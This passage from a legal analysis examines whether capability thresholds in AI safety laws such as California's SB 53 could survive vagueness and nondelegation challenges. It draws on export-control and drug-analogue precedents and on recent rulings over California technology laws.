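| Speech | Directly involved, so a stricter test | Little involved, unless the fine punishes a statement | Arguable |

The disclosure duty would probably survive a vagueness challenge. The developer can publish both scores, so if it guesses wrong, it publishes a report that it did not strictly owe. The vagueness test is stricter when a law affects speech, but the usual worry is that people will stay silent for fear of breaking an unclear law, and here a nervous company would say more than it must. A developer that objects to the state making it use the words "expert-level" has a more natural claim directly under the First Amendment.

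The developer's lack-of-notice argument is strongest against the fine. Suppose the developer looked at the 38%, concluded in good faith that the model was below expert level, and filed nothing. The attorney general later relies on the 71%. If the statute has no scienter requirement and no agency has explained how to test, the developer can fairly say that nobody told it which number to use. The Congressional Research Service mentions one ruling of this kind, which found a drug law vague as applied because scientists could not agree whether it covered a substance. The argument would be much weaker if the developer's internal emails called the model expert-level, or if the developer could have asked the regulator and chose not to.

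A shutdown order mostly removes the notice problem, because it tells the company what to stop and penalties follow only if the company carries on. The concern shifts to arbitrary enforcement. An official could apply the 71% standard to one company and the 38% standard to a rival with a nearly identical model, and both decisions would fit the words "expert-level assistance". In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court gave this danger little weight because the village had not yet enforced anything, so there was no evidence of unfair treatment. A shutdown order could produce such evidence. Its severity would also make this the most sympathetic case for Gorsuch's view of civil penalties, although the four justices who stressed the gravity of deportation were talking about exile, which is far more serious than losing a product. The government's position would be far stronger if it had published a testing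 method in advance and used it on every developer.

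## Older laws that regulate things by what they can do

Congress and federal agencies have long regulated objects by their purpose, function or resemblance to something else. Exporters and drug sellers convicted under these laws have often argued that the wording was too vague. Appeals courts have mostly disagreed, though some defendants won on other grounds that matter just as much for a law about AI capabilities. Gun laws also define weapons by function, but the Supreme Court's recent decisions in *VanDerStok* and *Cargill* concerned what the words meant, not whether they were too vague.

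### A control panel for a larger press

In 1988, the Commerce Department's Control List required a license to export hot isostatic presses with chambers at least five inches across, along with "specially designed" components, accessories and controls. The presses squeeze material equally from all sides and can make carbon material dense enough for nuclear missile parts. The list used the phrase "specially designed" more than 100 times without defining it.

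Walter Lachman, Maurice Subilia and two companies agreed in 1985 to sell India an 18-inch press. In January 1987 they changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no license. On the same day, Subilia stated in a signed letter that the control panel and other subsystems would have spare capacity for a larger vessel later. The small press had only two heating zones, but the panel they shipped had controllers for five and a switch that could turn off the other three. In 1991 their engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

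A jury convicted them of exporting the panel without a license, but the trial judge threw out the verdict because he found the phrase unconstitutionally vague. Commerce officials had interpreted it differently from one another. At a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the body through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, the American delegation had said that the phrase meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". Under that interpretation, the panel needed no license because it also ran the small press.

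The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reinstated the convictions in *United States v. Lachman* (2004). Judge Dyk found that dictionaries supported both the narrow reading and a broader one, and chose the broader one because exporters could otherwise escape the law by adding a harmless second use. Under that reading, an item is specially designed if its maker meant it to work with the controlled equipment and it can do so in practice, not just in theory.

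Dyk held that, on that reading, the rule was not vague. It applied to sophisticated companies that routinely consult lawyers, and the defendants could have asked Commerce for an advisory opinion. Officials' private views and their remarks at industry seminars made no difference.

Dyk did recognize that an unclear regulation cannot support a penalty if the agency has published contradictory readings, or if ordinary legal tools cannot settle the meaning and the agency has not published its own reading in time. An AI developer could argue that the second situation applies. The purpose of export law was enough to choose between two readings of "specially designed", but the purpose of California's SB 53, preventing mass harm, does not show which experts set the "expert-level" standard.

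*Lachman* is also a limited precedent for AI because its test depends on the maker's intention as well as the machine's ability. Few if any developers build a model to help people make weapons, so a similar test would exclude nearly every model that capability thresholds are meant to cover. But the case does show why drafters add descriptions to numerical limits, since the sellers avoided a clear five-inch limit by going a tenth of an inch under it.

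### Two microchips and a riflescope

The State Department's Munitions List, which covers military goods, used similar wording. Its Category XI(c) included electronic parts "specifically designed or modified for use with" military equipment described elsewhere in the category, "except for such items as are in normal commercial use". Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. In June 2006 they made two unlicensed shipments of phase shifters, small chips that adjust the timing of a wave, and a jury convicted them both.

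In *US v. Wu* (2013), the First Circuit held that Category XI was not vague as applied to Wu and Wei. Chief Judge Lynch acknowledged that an ordinary person might not recognize the chips as military. But Chitron sought out military customers, Wu promoted himself as an expert in export compliance, and suppliers' paperwork had warned the company that the chips fell under Category XI. Wu and Wei could also have asked the State Department for an official ruling, and the statute punished only willful violations.

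The court also thought it was clear which facts a prosecutor had to prove: what the chips were for, which equipment they worked with and whether they had normal commercial uses. A rule is not vague just because those facts might be hard to establish. AI developers are at least as expert in their trade as Chitron was. However, SB 53 is less clear about which facts matter, because it does not specify test conditions.

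The First Circuit nevertheless threw out the phase shifter convictions, because the trial judge had told jurors not to question the State Department's conclusion that the chips were on the list. The department reached that conclusion about one chip 18 months after the shipments, and about the other only when it certified the point to the court before trial. When Chitron shipped the chips in June 2006, the government was divided over how to classify them. Commerce had classified them as dual-use goods in 2002, but a Defense Department committee had privately told the manufacturer in 2003 that the State Department should control them. The jury should have been left to decide for itself whether the chips fell within the category on the day they were shipped.

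The same trial also involved a control with a numerical threshold. Wu and Wei had shipped signal converters, which Commerce's list controlled if their makers rated them to work from -55°C to 125°C. The trial judge gave a similar instruction about Commerce's conclusions, but this time the First Circuit called any error harmless because the manufacturer's ratings clearly placed the converters on the list. It upheld all twelve of Wu's convictions on those counts. By then, the State Department had proposed replacing the general descriptions in Category XI with a "positive list" of specific items, which appeared to include phase shifters.

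Official rulings are little help to people who never hear of them. In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. The Munitions List covered "riflescopes manufactured to military specifications". At trial, an official testified that the State Department considered this model covered, but would not say what the specifications were or why the scope met them. The judge told the jury to accept the department's conclusion and later sentenced Pulungan to four years in prison.

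The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction in *US vs Doli Pulungan* (2009). Judge Easterbrook accepted that the list had to describe "attributes rather than names", since manufacturers keep changing their model names. But he compared relying on an unpublished decision based on secret criteria to the tactics of "totalitarian régimes", and held that the government had to prove the scope met the list's description.

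The conviction failed because the government did not prove that Pulungan knew the scope needed a license, which it conceded it had to show. Its evidence showed only that he believed Indonesia was under an arms embargo, though the embargo had ended in 2005. Leupold had asked the State Department about the scope and received an answer in 2003, but Pulungan was not in the trade, and the government did not contend that he knew about the answer.

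Easterbrook suggested that the department keep its general description and add, after the words "including but not limited to", every model it had tested and found to be covered. An AI regulator could do the same, which would give developers of later models real examples to compare with their own.

More detailed wording has not ended the vagueness challenges. The State Department's rules now define "specially designed" and exempt some parts that have commercial equivalents. Prosecutors accused Quadrant Magnetics, a magnet company, of sending a Chinese company about 70 drawings containing controlled technical data. Quadrant called the search for commercial equivalents a "guessing game" because such magnets had been everywhere for decades, according to Trade Law Daily's *Defendants in Criminal Case Argue ITAR Specially Designed Provision Unconstitutionally Vague* (2024). District Judge David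 Hale rejected that argument in July 2024. According to JD Supra, he held that the rules give companies fair notice that they need a license if they cannot show that the exemption applies.

No appeals court reviewed that ruling. In February 2025 the court said a vagueness claim about technical-data licensing needed more examination at trial, as Briseño (2025) reported in *Magnetics Co. Loses Constitutional Grounds Dismissal Bid*. A month later the court declared a mistrial because the government had withheld documents, according to Wilson (2025) in *Mistrial Declared In Magnet Co. Export Control Violation Case*. The case ended with the *Quadrant Magnetics LLC Plea Agreement* (2026).

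Hale's approach puts the burden of doubt on the exporter, who can always apply for a license. An AI law could reasonably require developers to report when in doubt, but requiring them to hold back a model would be much harsher.

### Listed drugs and their analogues

Federal drug law uses both a list and a description. The Controlled Substances Act lists drugs by name in schedules, so a chemist can usually settle whether a powder contains one. But a seller can easily evade the list by switching to a slightly different molecule. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 therefore treats an unlisted substance as if it were on the strictest schedule when it is meant for human consumption and resembles a drug on one of the top two schedules.

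The government accepts that it must prove two things. The substance's chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to the listed drug's. The substance must also have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. He argued at trial that he had not known the law controlled them, but the judge's instructions did not require the jury to find that he had known. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the instructions were inadequate and sent the case back. Prosecutors must show either that the seller knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

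McFadden had also argued that the statute would be too vague unless prosecutors had to prove more knowledge than this. Justice Thomas replied that the statute was unambiguous and that a scienter requirement reduces vagueness anyway. He added that if the similarity test was itself indeterminate, the extra knowledge McFadden wanted "would do nothing to cure that infirmity". *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024), filed in a later case, quotes that passage. The Court did not say how similar two chemicals have to be.

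A knowledge requirement like this would help AI developers by protecting a company that honestly believed its model fell short of expert level. The statute would still apply to a company that knew its model matched an expert, even if the company had never read the statute. The requirement would not define for a jury where expert level begins.

Five months after *McFadden*, Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, discussed the similarity test in *United States v. Makkar* (2015). Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a small-town convenience store in Oklahoma. When questions arose about the incense they sold, they offered to let state officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came in, but federal prosecutors still charged them.

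Gorsuch noticed that the Analogue Act resembled the residual clause that the Supreme Court had struck down in *Johnson* that June. Both extend a list of named items to similar unnamed ones. He called the meaning of "substantially similar" an "open question" and worried that courts would face an "analytical swamp" of individual challenges.

He did not have to decide that question. The court overturned the convictions because the trial judge had let jurors infer that the men knew the incense was similar in structure to a listed drug merely because they knew it had a similar effect to marijuana. Gorsuch pointed out that Tylenol and aspirin have similar effects, but most scientists put them in different chemical groups. The court also held that the jury should have heard about the offer to have the incense tested.

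Appeals courts have continued to uphold the Act. The Ninth Circuit did so in 2015, relying on the knowledge requirement. The Second Circuit followed its own 2018 decision rejecting a challenge to "substantially similar". The Fourth Circuit quoted Gorsuch's remark about the open question but rejected a challenge that the defendant had failed to raise at trial. Still, the vagueness complaint has some merit. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued in its brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that courts use markedly different tests for structural similarity because scientists have not agreed on one.

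The government's brief describes a case in which the Act worked as Congress intended. Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie sold "spice" as potpourri, at about 90 times the normal price, and customers smoked it. Each time the government listed the drug in their product, they switched to another. One of these was XLR-11, which prosecutors called an analogue of JWH-018, a listed drug.

In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected the vagueness challenge. It read the structural test to require that two chemicals have mostly the same arrangement of atoms and bonds, and an expert had testified that these two had the same core. The separate test for effects narrowed the law further. XLR-11 had been on the schedules for a decade by the time of the ruling. In *Touby*, the Supreme Court upheld the government's power to list a new drug temporarily.

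### Which protections mattered most

The four laws had different combinations of protections against a vagueness challenge.

| Wording | Knowledge required | Published criteria | Way to ask first | Expert trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" (*Lachman*) | That the panel needed a license, under the trial judge's instruction | Size of the press, but no definition of the phrase | Yes | Yes |
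| Parts for military electronics (*Wu*) | Willful violation | Examples of the equipment, and an exception for commercial use | Yes, but the answers were not public | Yes |
| "Military specifications" (*Pulungan*) | That the scope needed a license, which the government failed to prove | None | Yes, but only the maker had asked | Not the defendant |
| "Substantially similar" (*McFadden*) | That the drug was controlled, or the features that made it so | Named drugs for comparison | None that the Court relied on | No |

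Scienter seems to have mattered most. The Analogue Act has survived even though it applies to shopkeepers and the courts upholding it did not rely on any advisory procedure. But the government lost its case against Pulungan because of the same requirement, and legislatures may prefer not to give AI developers that defense. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to including a scienter requirement, since its deadline runs from when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred.

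These precedents give weaker support to an AI law that imposes fines without a knowledge requirement. The government would have to rely more on the looser vagueness test for civil penalties and business regulation. It could also offer advisory rulings. As in *Lachman* and *Wu*, these would count in its favor even if developers did not use them. But Pulungan's case suggests the government should publish the rulings, especially if the law also covers companies that modify other developers' models.

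### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A chemist can examine a molecule's structure before anyone sells it, and that structure will be the same at trial. Lachman's panel likewise had its five heating controllers when it shipped. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are also fixed at release, but nobody can simply read the model's abilities from them. Developers discover abilities by testing, and users may discover more by wording requests differently, connecting new tools or training the model further.

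This makes advisory rulings less useful. Commerce could have told Lachman whether his panel needed a license, and the answer would have stayed correct as long as the panel and the rules stayed the same. If an agency cleared a model in March, it would be relying on the tests available then. If a user found a way in June to get expert-level help with a pathogen from the model, the developer would need to know whether the March ruling still protected it.

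*Wu* makes this harder, because the jury has to decide whether an item met the description when it was shipped. Later evidence about a chip's design can settle that, but the June discovery might mean either that the model had the ability all along or that the user's tools and extra training supplied it.

Drugs are partly like models in this respect, since people may learn a new compound's effects only by taking it. But the Analogue Act also tests a compound's chemical structure, which a seller can check in advance. The closest equivalent for AI is training compute. A developer below SB 53's compute threshold knows that the law does not cover its model. The AI Incident Reporting Act sets no compute threshold. Unless the Secretary of Commerce adds one, the Act will resemble an analogue law that tests only for effects.

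The comparison with drugs also shows why compute is a weak substitute for capability. Drugs with different structures can have similar effects, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can match the capabilities of one trained with more.

The older laws also compare an object with something specific, such as JWH-018 or a press with a five-inch chamber. But the term "expert-level" compares a model with unnamed people, and the early version of SB 1047 compared it with largely hypothetical models.

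Finally, several of the defendants who lost had behaved as if they knew they were breaking the law. Wu and Wei hid from suppliers that their customers were in China, and Galecki and Ritchie's company kept secret storage units. Courts treated this concealment as evidence that the defendants understood the rules well enough. A developer that published its test results and openly argued that its model fell below the threshold would have a much stronger claim that the law was unclear.

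## How courts have ruled on vagueness challenges to AI and technology laws

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on a capability threshold for frontier models, whether in SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or any other law. The nearest rulings concern three other California laws, on children's data, AI training data and social media feeds. In each case a company or trade group asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop enforcement while the lawsuit continues. At that stage a judge mainly decides whether the challenger will probably win, so these rulings could still change. They are relevant because the judges had to decide how precise words like "material", which SB 53 also uses, must be in laws that regulate technology companies.

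### Children's data and "material" harm

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel kept five provisions of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act blocked because they were probably too vague. The Act, which the legislature passed in 2022, covers businesses whose online services children under 18 are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect.

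One of the five provisions prohibits a business from using personal information if it knows, or has reason to know, that the use is "materially detrimental" to the physical or mental health or "well-being" of "a child". Three more restrict profiling children by default, collecting or keeping unnecessary data, and reusing data for a new purpose. Each of these three allows the practice if the business can show a compelling reason why it is in the "best interests of children". The fifth bans using dark patterns, which are interface designs that impair a user's choices, to get unneeded data from children, to make them give up privacy protections or to lead them into anything "materially detrimental".

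California argued that "materially detrimental" means causing meaningful harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco or gambling. Smith called these extreme cases and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the Act gave no guidance. The wording also referred to "a child", so a company with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material. Penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

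California defended the phrase "best interests" by pointing to family law, where judges have used it for decades. Smith agreed that it is clear enough there, but only because a family judge applies it to one child after hearing the facts. A business would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service.

The words "reason to know" did not make the provisions clear enough either. Smith contrasted them with a federal drug law that applies to people who have reasonable cause to believe that a cold medicine ingredient will be used to make illegal drugs. Guilt under that law depends on facts the seller actually knew. Under the California provisions, a business had to know, or have reason to know, that its conduct would cause *material* harm, and nobody had explained what "material" meant.

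This limits what drafters can take from the older laws on exports and drugs, where knowledge requirements were the main reason vagueness challenges failed. Requiring that a developer knew its model's test score would probably help the government, but requiring that it knew the score showed a "serious" risk would help much less. The AI Incident Reporting Act partly has this weakness, because a developer's duty to report can depend on whether it knew or reasonably believed that an ability "could pose serious risks".

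NetChoice won this part of the case as a facial challenge, even though California had named conduct that the Act clearly covered. Under the rule in *Hoffman Estates*, one clear application should have been enough to save the provisions. Smith relied on a 1999 plurality opinion that allows a facial challenge when "vagueness permeates the text" of a law, and he did not discuss the *Hoffman Estates* rule.

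The panel was much stricter about NetChoice's free speech claims. It refused to block the whole Act because NetChoice had not built a record of all the businesses and activities the Act covers, a task the court admitted might be "unrealistic". So in the Ninth Circuit, a facial challenge may be easier to bring on vagueness grounds than on free speech grounds.

### What the panel left alone

The panel lifted the injunction on the rest of the Act, except for a risk-report duty and related provisions that it had blocked in 2024. Under the coverage clause, the Act applies to services "likely to be accessed by children". Companies determine this from six indicators, including whether a "significant number of children" routinely use the service. NetChoice challenged the clause as a restriction on speech, so the panel did not decide whether "significant" was clear enough. But Smith observed that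 companies often already have the audience data they need to apply that indicator.

The Act also requires companies to estimate children's ages with "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of their data practices. The district judge rejected a vagueness challenge to this requirement, though it sounds as loose as the wording that failed. On appeal, the panel addressed only free speech and sent the provision back for more evidence.

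A company that doubts its age estimates can instead give every user the protections meant for children. Smith mentioned this option only in connection with speech, but it also eases the notice problem, because a cautious company always has a safe course. An AI law could similarly let a developer avoid any argument over whether a model is "expert-level" by treating the model as if it were and adopting the required safeguards. That would be a small burden if the safeguards were a report and some extra testing, but a very large one if they included keeping the model off the market.

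### A "high-level summary" of training data

California's AB 2013 is closer to the frontier AI laws because it regulates AI developers directly. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, how many data points it contains, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

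Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, sued over AB 2013, a law on training data transparency, on December 29, 2025, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that supports the law. The company objected that the law was vague and forced it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that the statute gave no guidance on which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail a developer must provide, and that developers would therefore disclose too much to be safe.

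Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction against California's AI training disclosure law on March 4, 2026. He conceded that the phrase "high-level summary" was not "the picture of clarity standing alone", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. But the law lists twelve topics immediately after the phrase. The company had argued that the list was open-ended, so developers could not know what else to include. Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit had approved criteria with no list of factors at all, so an incomplete list was probably enough.

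Bernal was also not persuaded by the company's objection that the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point." The company had used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the industry found the word ambiguous. Its question about licensed systems failed because it had not said it had any. He put off the harder question of whether the law's references to "training" and "development" data mean different things until there was evidence of how the industry uses those terms.

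Several of these answers depended on treating the case as an as-applied challenge, in which a company cannot rely on other developers' problems, although the motion had also attacked the law on its face. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He left open the possibility that better evidence would change the result.

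His point about "dataset" is weaker than it looks, because people can use a word comfortably and still disagree about its limits, for example over whether ten crawls of the web make one dataset or ten. But such disagreements matter less under AB 2013, since the statute accepts general ranges and estimates. OpenAI and xAI have also managed some form of compliance by publishing disclosures that group their data into broad categories, such as public internet data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). These disclosures don't settle how much detail the state can demand.

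The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question concerns the open-ended list that Bernal thought harmless. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The disclosure duty remains in force and the district court case is on hold until it does.

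The company is still arguing vagueness on appeal, but the court could decide the case on speech or trade secrets without ruling on vagueness. A broad ruling on speech would have the larger consequences. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear such a ruling could invalidate existing and future transparency laws. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework would be an obvious target.

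### One more ruling and two suits without one

YouTube brought the third vagueness challenge, against California's SB 976, which restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. Meta and TikTok also sued over the law, but only on free speech grounds. The law limits minors to one hour a day on these feeds unless a "verified parent" changes the limit. YouTube argued that the statute defines "parent" but not "verified", and that many procedures might count as verification.

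Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on August 5. He used a legal dictionary's definition of "verify" as to prove that something is true, or confirm it. Operators therefore had notice that they must check that a person is the child's parent, although the procedure for doing so was left open. A duty to find out whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" is less clear, because it leaves open both how to test the model and what result would count.

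xAI challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. The law requires developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department intervened against the state two weeks later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The foundation counts the case as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force.

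The department relied on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified differences in how the law treats people. A court could accept that argument even if every word of the statute were clear. The case is not known to have produced a ruling on vagueness. Such a ruling would have been useful because "reasonably foreseeable risks" is very close to SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk".

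xAI's Minnesota suit challenges a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic images of intimate body parts not shown in the original picture. Each violation can cost $500,000. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free speech theories in the complaint. A federal judge denied an injunction on September 4, 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not address the law's constitutionality, and xAI appealed. A month later, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that xAI had blocked the law, which is hard to reconcile with the September denial unless a court has since changed the result. Neither account mentions a vagueness ruling.

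Minnesota's law regulates a tool by what the tool produces. The company had pleaded vagueness against AB 2013, but vagueness is not among the theories listed against Minnesota's law, even though its penalties are far more explicit. This is possibly because anyone can look at an image and see whether it shows what the statute describes. Lawyers leave out claims for many reasons, so the omission is only weak evidence that capability wording is safer when it describes a visible output.

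### Which phrases failed and which survived

The three rulings give five phrases to compare.

| Phrase | Law | Ruling so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Materially detrimental" to a child's "well-being" | Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Probably too vague | Possible harms run from exploitation to hurt feelings, and harm to one child is enough |
| "Best interests of children" | Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Probably too vague | The family-law meaning depends on facts about one child |
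| "High-level summary" | AB 2013 | Probably clear enough | Twelve listed topics follow it |
| "Dataset" and "data point" | AB 2013 | Probably clear enough | xAI used "dataset" itself and did not allege that the industry found it ambiguous |
| "Verified" parent | SB 976 | Probably clear enough | The word has an ordinary dictionary meaning |

The phrases that failed require a company to predict an effect on people it will never meet and judge how good or bad that effect is, while those that survived require it to describe its own records or confirm a fact. A company that misreads "materially detrimental" could also owe a penalty for every child affected, whereas one that misreads AB 2013's "high-level summary" can add a paragraph to its website. AB 2013 itself sets no penalty, although Popular AI points to the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it.

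These five phrases are a small sample, and all of them come from California laws and courts within the Ninth Circuit. The type of challenge also affected the results. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, while Bernal and Davila considered the facts of the companies before them. "High-level summary" might have done worse in a facial challenge, and a company that used children's data to promote gambling would surely have lost an as-applied one.

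### Applying the pattern to SB 53

A developer would argue that "foreseeable and material risk" has the same flaw as "materially detrimental". SB 53 doesn't define "material", and the developer must predict what unknown users will do. But SB 53 is much more specific about the harm, which must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so hurt feelings or an injury to a single user clearly wouldn't qualify.

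SB 53 doesn't say how probable such an incident must be for the risk to count as material. If a developer's staff estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model would contribute to one, the statute would give them no way to tell whether that risk was material. California could borrow from securities law, where courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size. Under that approach, even a tiny chance of mass death might qualify, and perhaps every frontier model would present a material risk. The developer would answer with the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on "best interests". Courts in securities cases consider what would matter to a reasonable investor, and SB 53 doesn't identify an equivalent person whose view would determine what is material.

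"Foreseeable" is easier to defend. It comes from negligence law, which already expects people to anticipate harm to strangers. Unlike "best interests of children", it would be used in much the same way in its new setting. "Foreseeable and material risk" seems more likely to survive a vagueness challenge than "materially detrimental" was, mostly because of the numbers that follow it.

It is harder to predict how a court would rule on "expert-level assistance." SB 53 does not say who counts as an expert, and it has no list of tasks comparable to AB 2013's twelve topics. The state's best argument would be that the industry already uses the term. If a developer's published framework uses "expert-level" as one of its own thresholds, a judge who followed Bernal would be unlikely to accept a claim that the developer doesn't understand it.

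That argument could weaken over time. Companies writing their own thresholds may publish incompatible tests for expert-level help. A challenger could then offer evidence that the industry disagrees about the meaning, which the AB 2013 complaint lacked.

The result may also depend on the duty being challenged. SB 53's duty to publish a framework resembles the one in AB 2013, because the company describes its own practices under headings the statute supplies. The duty to report a critical safety incident is closer to the one in the children's law, because a developer must decide whether a model's deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk and can be fined if it decides wrongly.

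### Did free speech make the difference?

The strict result in the children's case seems to rest mainly on the wording of "materially detrimental" and "best interests", though courts do demand more clarity from laws that affect speech. Smith quoted the Supreme Court's instruction to apply the vagueness doctrine rigorously "when speech is involved", but in his reasoning about the two phrases he never identified any speech that the provisions restrict. The district judge had treated the provisions as speech regulations because of the Act's coverage clause, a view of the clause that the panel rejected. Even so, that judge had found that NetChoice would probably lose its facial free speech challenge to them. A state defending a safety law would certainly ask another court to limit the decision to laws that affect speech, and the court could do so.

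The AB 2013 case supports the same conclusion, because the vagueness claim failed even though the law openly compels companies to speak. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, though he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its speech claim. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes an emerging consensus for this approach, citing a federal court in New York that used it to dismiss a challenge to an algorithmic pricing disclosure law. On appeal, California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief that argues for a relaxed standard for any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products.

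Whether a law restricted speech had its clearest effect on the procedure for reviewing vagueness claims. Judge Davila found that SB 976 did not restrict YouTube's speech, so he judged the vagueness claim only on the facts before him. A developer challenging a pure safety duty, such as an order to withdraw a model or repair a safeguard, should expect the same treatment unless it can show that the duty restricts speech.

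A developer challenging a law might argue that a model's answers are speech. Judge Davila distinguished between feeds that predict what a user will find interesting, which he did not consider expressive, and rules against content such as hate speech, which reflect a company's moral judgment. By analogy, a model's ability to help design a pathogen would not be expressive, but the developer's policy on what the model should refuse might be. A law that dictated refusals could therefore raise a speech question that a law about testing would not, although preventing mass death is about as strong a justification as a state can have.

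Reporting duties are more open to challenge. In 2024, the same Ninth Circuit panel blocked the part of the children's law that made companies report on the risks their services posed to children. It held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and described a duty to give opinions on "material detriment to children" as "vague and onerous". SB 53 also requires companies to assess risks and publish the results, but those risks involve weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the children's law made companies judge potentially harmful content on their platforms.

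SB 53's reports fall somewhere between those risk reports and the factual summaries in AB 2013. A test score is a fact about a product, but the conclusion that the score indicates catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. A developer would therefore be more likely to get the strictest review by challenging the duty to publish that conclusion than by challenging a duty to run the test. The pending AB 2013 decision may affect such a challenge in California, where federal judges must follow the Ninth Circuit, but judges hearing a challenge to New York's or Illinois's law would be free to disagree with it.

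## Whether Congress can let others set the threshold

Congress can avoid much of the vagueness problem by letting an agency set a capability threshold, since the agency can name the test, the tools and the passing score in a rule. But a company can then object that Congress has given the agency a decision the Constitution assigns to Congress. Under current law, this objection would very probably fail against all three House bills. Under a stricter test that Justice Gorsuch has proposed, it would have a real chance of succeeding against parts of them. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act raise a separate problem.

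### A test that almost every statute passes

Congress may leave decisions to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Chief Justice Taft wrote this in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President raise or lower tariffs by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad. Courts now ask whether the statute sets a general policy and limits the official's authority clearly enough for a judge to tell whether the official has stayed within those limits.

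The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of such guidance, both in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). One let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, with no guidance on when or why to do so. The other let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for any industry, guided by little more than the aim of reviving the economy.

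The Court came close to a third such ruling in 1980, in a case usually called *Benzene*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. Its statute required it to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". The agency took this to mean the lowest level industry could manage, and did not first show that 10 parts per million posed a significant danger. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, read the statute to require the agency to show this, partly because the delegation might otherwise be unconstitutional. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapors significant. Only Justice Rehnquist wanted to strike the provision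 down.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is a closer analogy to AI because it concerned an emergency power over new and poorly understood products. Congress had let the Attorney General temporarily put a drug on the strictest schedule when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General had to give 30 days' notice and consider the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. A listing lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension.

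Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were prosecuted over a stimulant called Euphoria, which the government had listed this way. They argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an official's decision creates a crime. The Court unanimously upheld the law. It did not decide whether crimes require more guidance, because it found these limits sufficient even if they do.

### Why Congress need not say how much is too much

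The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the EPA tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles. It could not identify a concentration of ozone below which nobody would be harmed, so any standard above zero left some risk. The American Trucking Associations and others argued that nothing in the Act specified how strict to make the standards.

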